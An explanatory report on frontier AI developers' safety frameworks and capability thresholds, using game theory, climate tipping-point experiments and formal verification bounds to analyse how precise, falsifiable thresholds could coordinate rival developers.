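# Formal Safety Specifications and Evaluation Thresholds as Means of Coordinating AI Developers

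## Safety thresholds, specifications and the companies that use them

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Since 2023 a dozen AI companies have published safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities each company tests its models for and what it will do when they appear. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards, restrict release or stop. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter against misuse, a limit on who gets access, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

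Each framework binds only one company, but any developer's models could be dangerous. If one developer blocks requests for help with a biological weapon and a rival's equally capable model answers them, the person who wants the weapon will use the rival's model. Safeguards also take resources. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

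All three companies acknowledge in their frameworks that one developer's safeguards do less good if others don't adopt similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that some protections lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that if a rival released a system without comparable safeguards, this would limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce the risk.

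Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then took much more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own firm, but rivals can only copy or match a practice they can see, which is the argument for precise targets. Whether a visible target changes what rivals choose is a question for game theory.

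### Proof and test

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to support a proof or a bound. The simplest kind requires that for every input *x* in a stated set *X*, the output *f(x)* lies in a stated safe set *S*. For a program that doses insulin, *X* might be every glucose reading the sensor can deliver and *S* every dose below a fixed maximum. A proof would cover every such reading, including those never tested. Where such a guarantee is too hard to prove, the specification can instead limit the probability of failure, P(*f(x)* outside *S*) ≤ ε, under stated assumptions about where the inputs come from.

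To apply an evaluation threshold, a developer runs the model on a sample of tasks and compares its score with a set limit. The result covers only those tasks, and any claim about other tasks is an inference. By a statistical rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is less than 1 percent, provided real use resembles the trials. If a model has millions of users, a 1 percent failure rate would still mean many failures.

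Developers nonetheless rely on tests, because the hard part of a formal specification is writing down *S*. "No dose above ten units" is easy to state as a set of outputs, but nobody knows how to state "no meaningful help with a weapon" that way, because the same sentence may be harmless when a student reads it and enable someone with a laboratory to build the weapon.

### Compute, capability and risk

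Developers and lawmakers have drawn safety lines on three different quantities.

The easiest quantity to measure is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for new tests after either a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. Compute is convenient because a developer can know it before training begins, but two models with the same compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

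Capability thresholds are tied more directly to potential harm. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches "High" when its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

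A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm that must not be exceeded, whatever capability causes the harm. In a well-known example from civil aviation, designers of large aircraft must show that a catastrophic system failure has a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The closest equivalent in Anthropic's current policy is qualitative. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves who steal the weights will become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but it does not give a figure for "significantly".

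An advantage of a risk threshold is that it takes safeguards into account, so a very capable model can pass if it has strong protections. The drawback is that somebody has to estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. The labels in the frameworks are also unreliable. For example, Meta defines its "risk thresholds" by how much help a model gives towards a threat scenario, so they are effectively capability thresholds.

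### From threat to consequence

A threshold works only in combination with a threat, a trigger, a test, a decision-maker, a safeguard and a consequence, and a weakness in any one part can make the others ineffective. Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons shows how these parts connect.

The threat is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who uses a model to make and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The trigger is the test result or other finding that counts as crossing the threshold, in this case that the model would significantly help such a person. Researchers call this help "uplift", which is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, so the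 two companies could in principle test the same model and reach different findings.

Anthropic combined several kinds of evidence to assess its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company ran trials with novices, measured how well the model automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Such scores depend on the tester's effort. A tester who gives the model poor instructions or too few attempts will record a low score and conclude that the model is safe. Only seven of the twelve policies in the survey state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities.

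Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgement. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. Both bodies must explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists, including the risk from rivals' models. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

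The safeguards for this threshold are classifiers that screen requests and answers, looser access for vetted users only, bounties for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security controls on the model weights. OpenAI's November 2026 article *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts the company's protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

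Anthropic's policy has changed most in the last link, the consequence. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a model if the model was far enough below the existing thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company promised to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. The 2026 policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, and only for models past its threshold for automated AI research (AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems). The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections fall short of theirs. In other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause.

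### What makes a threshold falsifiable

A developer might promise, "We will strengthen our safeguards if the model becomes significantly better at hacking." Or it might promise: "We will run this model 200 times on this fixed set of tasks, with these tools and this time limit. If it succeeds in 100 or more runs, we will not release it until an outside team has failed to break our filters." An outsider with access to the results could show that the developer had broken the second promise, but not the first, because the developer decides what "significantly" means.

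The commitment should also specify the number of trials. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40 percent and the threshold is 50 percent. In 10 independent attempts, the model would reach five or more successes by chance about 37 percent of the time. In 200 attempts, it would reach 100 or more about 0.3 percent of the time. A developer that can choose the number of runs afterwards, or repeat a small test until it gets the result it wants, keeps most of the discretion that the threshold was supposed to remove.

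Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests every three months and mentioned a sixfold safety margin. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviews the policy's first year and reports that the latest tests finished three days late, that some lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and that those in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the margin. The company could see these lapses because the policy named an interval and a margin. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the margin with a more general requirement.

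That was partly moving the goalposts. Anthropic says in its defence that testing every three months led to rushed tests, and that the science of evaluation could not support a confident figure for the margin. A requirement can be easy to check and still be badly chosen. Anthropic has since moved away from numbers fixed in advance, and now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks, though xAI's text describes metrics that it "may utilize". Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility.

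A numerical threshold can also leave room for disagreement about whether it has been met. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is for the pace of progress to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, so a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the company's private data, concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic's August assessment had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and that on 10 November the company declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. They agreed on the factor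 of two but not on how to measure it, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From one company's policy to law

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Only these three companies had detailed policies when governments and developers met at the AI Seoul Summit later that month, as the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) recorded.

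Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. They also agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can both comply with very different thresholds. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, so at least eight signatories had not published one.

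Lawmakers have since adopted this approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

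The December 2025 survey, which appears to be METR's latest edition, shows how much the twelve policies share on paper:

| Element | Policies that contain it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

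Only six companies have all three elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development but no capability threshold that would trigger them. METR counted only whether a policy includes each element, so a firm promise and a heavily qualified one count equally.

The survey has also aged. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026. Four revisions followed by July, making nine versions in under three years. For the three largest frameworks, the latest known versions are these:

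| Developer | Framework | Latest known version | Its name for the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, current in December 2025 | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, current in December 2025 | Critical Capability Levels |

Anthropic's entry is the most certain, because Zinner was still quoting the wording of version 3.4 on 12 November 2026. OpenAI's is the least certain, because Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In early November, the newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included a tool for stopping AI workloads and a cybersecurity model, but no new framework. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind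 had a later version in force by December 2026.

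## How a precise threshold can change rivals' choices

One company's safety threshold affects its rivals only if it changes what they expect to gain from ignoring it. Game theory is the standard tool for working this out. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. In the two games below, two developers each choose to keep to a safety threshold ("careful") or ignore it ("fast"). The payoffs are made up, and the first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer whose choice labels the row.

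### When speed always pays

The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, a developer gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival goes fast, it gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast earns one more point either way, so both developers go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Promises to be careful don't help, because each developer does better by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own. A precise threshold on its own makes the promise clearer but doesn't change these payoffs, so both developers would still break it.

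A penalty can change this. Suppose an inspector catches a fast developer with probability *p*, and the developer then pays a fine *F*. Going fast still gains the developer 1 but costs it *pF* on average, so being careful is the better choice only if *pF* is greater than 1. If the inspector catches one breach in four, the fine must exceed 4, which is everything the developer could have earned by going fast while its rival was careful. At a 90 percent detection rate, a fine of 1.2 is enough. The penalty need not be imposed by a court (a later section covers actual fines). Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests bonds that a developer would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. Precision matters because it raises *p*. It is very hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, and when *p* is near zero, the fine would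 have to be impractically large.

Rivals can also punish each other if they play the game many times. Suppose each developer stays careful until it sees the other go fast, and then goes fast forever. A developer that cheats earns 4 per round until its rival notices and 1 per round afterwards. If it values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, and the rival takes *L* rounds to notice, cheating is worth the same as a steady 4 − 3*δᴸ* per round. Staying careful earns 3 per round, so it is at least as good as cheating when *δᴸ* is at least 1/3. With *δ* = 0.9, this condition holds if the rival notices within ten rounds, but not if it takes eleven.

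It is unclear how many rounds AI developers will get. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that very rapid progress could make the race more like a game played once, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.

### When care pays if others are careful

In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a developer prefers to be careful if its rival is careful too:

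| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Fast** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mistrust can lead two developers to race even when both would rather be careful. Let *q* be the probability that a developer's rival will be careful. The developer's expected payoff is 4*q* if it is careful and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, if it moves fast. Being careful therefore has the higher expected payoff only when *q* is above 2/3. If each developer is only 60 percent sure that the other will be careful, each expects to do better by moving fast.

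More rivals make this much harder. Suppose a developer has five rivals and a single fast one is enough to spoil the good outcome. If the rivals decide independently, the developer needs *q*⁵ to be at least 2/3, so it must be about 92 percent sure of each. At 90 percent each, it would be only 59 percent sure of all five, and it would go fast. Assuming independence is pessimistic, though. If all five would keep to a threshold for the same reason, such as a law that applies to everyone, the developer can be almost as sure of all five as it is of one.

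Askell and her co-authors give a general condition that covers both games. If *a* is the payoff when both are careful, *b* the payoff from being careful alone, *c* the payoff from being fast alone, and *d* the payoff when both are fast, care is rational when *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* > *qc* + (1 − *q*)*d*. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, this becomes 3*q* > 3*q* + 1, which is false for every *q*, so no amount of trust makes care rational in that game unless the payoffs change.

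### What the line adds

A precise threshold can give developers a focal point and common knowledge, make breaches detectable, and limit what each developer must give up. How much each of these helps depends on the game the developers are playing.

A focal point is a solution that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Suppose every developer is willing to stop somewhere, but one would stop at a 40 percent success rate on a hacking test and another at 60 percent. The stricter company may conclude that the other has defected, when it has only picked a different number. A single well-known threshold prevents this misunderstanding, and may be especially useful to companies that are nervous about negotiating directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists an agreed pause when thresholds are breached among the ways developers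 could collaborate, but warns that fear of antitrust action may deter them. Focal points help in the assurance game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where developers who know where to stop still have no reason to do so.

Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A developer's private plan to stop at a threshold does not reassure its rival, and if the developer realises that the rival is still suspicious, it may expect the rival to race and start racing itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans before a crisis, in a standard, time-stamped form. Each could then see what the others had committed to, and the registry would discourage cheap talk, meaning announcements that can be made without consequence. Common knowledge, too, is a remedy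 for the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma a public plan to be careful is cheap talk unless breaking it carries a penalty.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends on breaches being detectable, because detectability raises *p* in the penalty condition and shortens the delay *L* before a rival can respond. Askell and colleagues note that if an agreement is unclear, there may be no bright line between keeping it and breaking it that companies can respond to. They also note that the nuclear operators' scheme for policing themselves has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. However, companies may not want a bright line. Mengesha argues that firms resist codified triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

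Asking developers for a narrower commitment helps in both games. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree to stop competing on how little they spend on safety while still competing on research. A threshold for help with biological weapons, for instance, leaves developers free to compete on price or coding ability. If the narrower commitment raises the payoff from being careful alone from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, the trust required falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it halves the gain from speed in the prisoner's dilemma, *pF* need only exceed 0.5, but some penalty is still necessary.

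### A disaster that everyone shares

Researchers disagree about which game-theoretic model fits competition between AI developers. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people who favour racing to artificial general intelligence treat the pace of development as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper disputes this, arguing that racing increases various risks, that its benefits may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

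A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how both views can be partly right. Suppose that if either developer goes fast, a disaster takes *D* points from both. Against a careful rival, care earns 3 and speed earns 4 − *D*, so care is better once *D* exceeds 1. Against a fast rival, care earns −*D* and speed earns 1 − *D*, so speed is still better by one point however large *D* is, because the disaster happens either way. The shared loss turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game in which care is the better choice when *q* is above 1/*D*. If *D* is 10, a developer needs to be only a little over 10 percent sure that its rival will be careful.

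Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add time to this picture. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability moves ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Whether the firms race depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how risky racing is:

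- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, and keeping pace with safety forever is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of under 2 percent is enough to keep both firms racing, even though both would earn more if they paced together. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm and the leader can keep the frontier safe by itself until the other catches up. A large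 enough disaster can therefore restrain a race, at least when the leader has some room to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Experiments on climate change suggest that this assumption matters a lot.

### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied groups that had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. They found that the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which groups almost always avoid disaster. This held even when players didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

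Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty it takes. They divided 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into 50 groups of ten. Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first made non-binding pledges and then chose their actual contributions. A computerised wheel drew the threshold only after they had contributed, from a range that everyone knew in advance.

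The theory predicts a sharp cutoff in how uncertain the threshold can be before a selfish student stops buying expensive chips. An expensive chip costs a student €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the student. The chip is worth buying if *w* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. This protection is worth €1.50 when the range is 145 to 155 but only €0.75 when it is 140 to 160, so with the wider range a selfish student will leave the purchase to someone else.

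The average threshold was 150 in all five versions of the game, and ten groups played each one:

| Range of the threshold | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; 1 cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

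Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to eliminate success. The students in the 140-to-160 groups could have removed the risk entirely by contributing 16 chips each. This would have cost each student €7, and each would have got €8 back from the group's chips alone. Their pledges also became less reliable, as one would expect of cheap talk in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of these experiments, reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none, though perhaps too little to avoid crossing it.

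### How far this carries over to AI

Mengesha applies these findings to frontier AI, arguing that developers will invest too little in shared precautions if they disagree about where unacceptable risk begins and can't see how others plan to respond. The comparison is reasonable, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed only when the threshold's location was uncertain, so Mengesha overstates the result by writing that uncertainty about its consequences has the same effect. The actual result is mildly good news for AI, because nobody knows how bad an AI disaster would be, and uncertainty about consequences did not reduce cooperation in the experiments.

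The bigger problem is that AI developers face two thresholds, while the students faced only one. The first is the policy threshold, which a company or government chooses and can define as precisely as it likes. The second is the point at which a model becomes capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows where that is. A policy that sets its line at 50 percent on a hacking test is clear, but the real danger might begin at 30 percent or at 80.

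Climate policy has the same difficulty. The Paris Agreement names both 1.5°C and 2°C, and *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, attributes this to deep uncertainty about where dangerous climate change begins. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) warns that talk of tipping points leads people to confuse such policy benchmarks with properties of the climate itself.

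Suppose developers agree to stop when their models reach 120 on a capability scale, and the true danger point is equally likely to be anywhere from 120 to 220. A developer gains 1 by moving one point past the limit and loses 50 if there is a disaster. The extra point adds one percentage point of risk, for an expected loss of 0.5, so the developer gains by crossing the limit. Everyone knowing that the limit is 120 doesn't change this. If researchers could show that the danger point lay between 120 and 150, the same step would add 3.3 percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of about 1.7, and the developer would do better to stop.

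So a precise policy line cannot deter developers the way a precisely located danger point deterred players in the experiments. Developers can still use the line to see where others intend to stop, and a regulator or rival can attach a penalty to it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate change, writing that when the threshold is too uncertain for fear of it to work as a deterrent, countries need ways to enforce cooperation among themselves, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

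AI also differs from the experiments in ways unrelated to uncertainty. The students' chips added up, so a generous student could make up for a stingy one. If one developer releases a dangerous model, the others can't make up for it by being extra careful. On the other hand, the students were anonymous and played for real only once, while the frontier developers are few, know each other well and can respond to what they see each other do. The experiments are a good reason to research where the danger begins, but a much weaker reason to expect companies to respect a precise line without enforcement.

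### When knowing more about rivals makes a race worse

When scores on a common test are published, every developer also learns how close its rivals are. In 2013, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed that this knowledge can increase the danger.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

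They solve the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. If capabilities are public, the leading team looks only at its lead *Δ* over the runner-up and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so a close second place pushes it to take large risks. Putting some numbers into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

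| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In all three columns, risk is lowest when teams have no information about capabilities. With two hostile teams, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent. With five teams, the race is so dangerous that it hardly matters whether capabilities are private or public. But in the last column, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, public information is safer than private information because a team that can see it has a clear lead doesn't need to take risks.

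Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In one version of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in the company, such as METR, could shorten or eliminate the delay.

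The two results differ mainly because of what the teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, each team sets its safety level once and has no agreement to break, and the information concerns only who is ahead. In the 2026 model, a firm can see that its rival has broken the pattern and can race in response, which gives the rival a reason not to break it. Armstrong and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that developers could agree to move away from the race's natural outcome and that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

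So publishing test results is most likely to help when developers have already accepted a threshold and can respond to a breach. A result showing that a rival tested its model properly and held it back at the threshold raises *q* in the assurance game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, prompt results shorten the time in which a developer can gain from cheating. Results are most likely to do harm when there is no agreement or penalty and they show two developers nearly level, since each then learns that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Accurate results can also do harm if they reduce a developer's confidence in its rival. If a developer was 70 percent sure that its rival would not go fast, and a report of missing safeguards lowers this to 50 percent, the developer will go fast too.

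It would therefore make sense for companies to publish more about their conduct than about their models' capabilities. A company could announce whether a model had crossed the threshold and which safeguards were in place, and show the detailed scores only to an outside evaluator. If the model had crossed the threshold, rivals would still learn from the announcement that they were behind.

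## Formal specifications and safety cases

When a company announces that its safeguards are adequate, its rivals have to decide whether to believe it. A mathematical proof would ease this problem, because anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers build "guaranteed safe AI", meaning systems that come with proofs of safety or the nearest substitute that engineers can produce. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

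They object that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

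### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

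The insulin program's rule "no dose above ten units" concerns only its output, so an engineer can verify it without a model of the patient. A rule that blood sugar must never fall below 4 (in millimoles per litre) concerns an outcome, so verifying it requires a world model. A very simple one assumes that each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by at most 3, and that nothing else lowers it. If the program gives at most (*G* − 4)/3 units at a reading *G* above 4, blood sugar falls by at most *G* − 4 and so stays at or above 4. At a reading of 10, for example, the limit is 2 units, which lower blood sugar by at most 6.

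The verifier checks that the program stays within this limit at every reading. But the two assumptions about the patient may not hold. If she goes for a run after a dose of 2 units, and the exercise lowers her blood sugar by another 2, it could fall to 2, which is dangerous, even though every step of the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that these parts produce, and they set a condition for each part:

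- The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

The insulin model above fails the last condition because it leaves out exercise.

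The guarantee can be a proof that covers every input or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and both hold only if the world model is correct. The definition also allows an estimate that converges on such a bound as the verifier uses more computing power, though after any finite time it may be unknown how far the estimate is from the bound.

The paper ranks possible approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

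| Part and scale | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification, 0 to 7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
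| Verifier, 0 to 10 | No quantitative guarantee | 2: a standard set of tests | 10: a proof that people can read and check themselves |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. An evaluation threshold with a fixed, shared test reaches level 2, which already lets outsiders audit the results and compare systems. Competing developers can therefore have comparable results long before anyone has strong assurance.

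### One percent over a billion actions

The numbers become very demanding when a system acts often. Let an AI system take a billion actions, and let the specification allow at most a 1 percent chance that any of them causes a forbidden event. If action *i* causes the event with probability *pᵢ*, the union bound states that

P(at least one forbidden event) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*

With *n* = 10⁹ and the same limit *p* for every action, the right-hand side is at most 10⁹ × *p*. This guarantees the 1 percent target only if *p* is no more than 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion. The bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent and each has probability 10⁻¹¹, the chance of a forbidden event is 0.995 percent, only slightly below the bound.

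Testing cannot realistically establish such a figure. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, doing so would take 300 billion trials without a failure. At a thousand trials a second, that is about nine and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

A proof can bring *p* down to zero, but only relative to the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* per step, a system with a proof satisfies its specification over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. Over a billion steps, this lower bound is 99 percent for an *ε* of 10⁻¹¹, 37 percent for 10⁻⁹, and less than 0.01 percent for 10⁻⁸. The actual probability may be higher, because an error in the model removes the guarantee without necessarily causing an accident.

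The union bound and the formula are mathematics, but the value of *ε* is an empirical claim that needs evidence. Even a billion correct predictions by the model, with no errors, would support only an *ε* below 3 × 10⁻⁹ by the rule of thumb, and the guaranteed probability of no failure over the next billion steps would be about 5 percent. The proof therefore replaces the problem of ruling out rare failures of the system with that of ruling out rare errors in the model, which is just as hard to do by testing.

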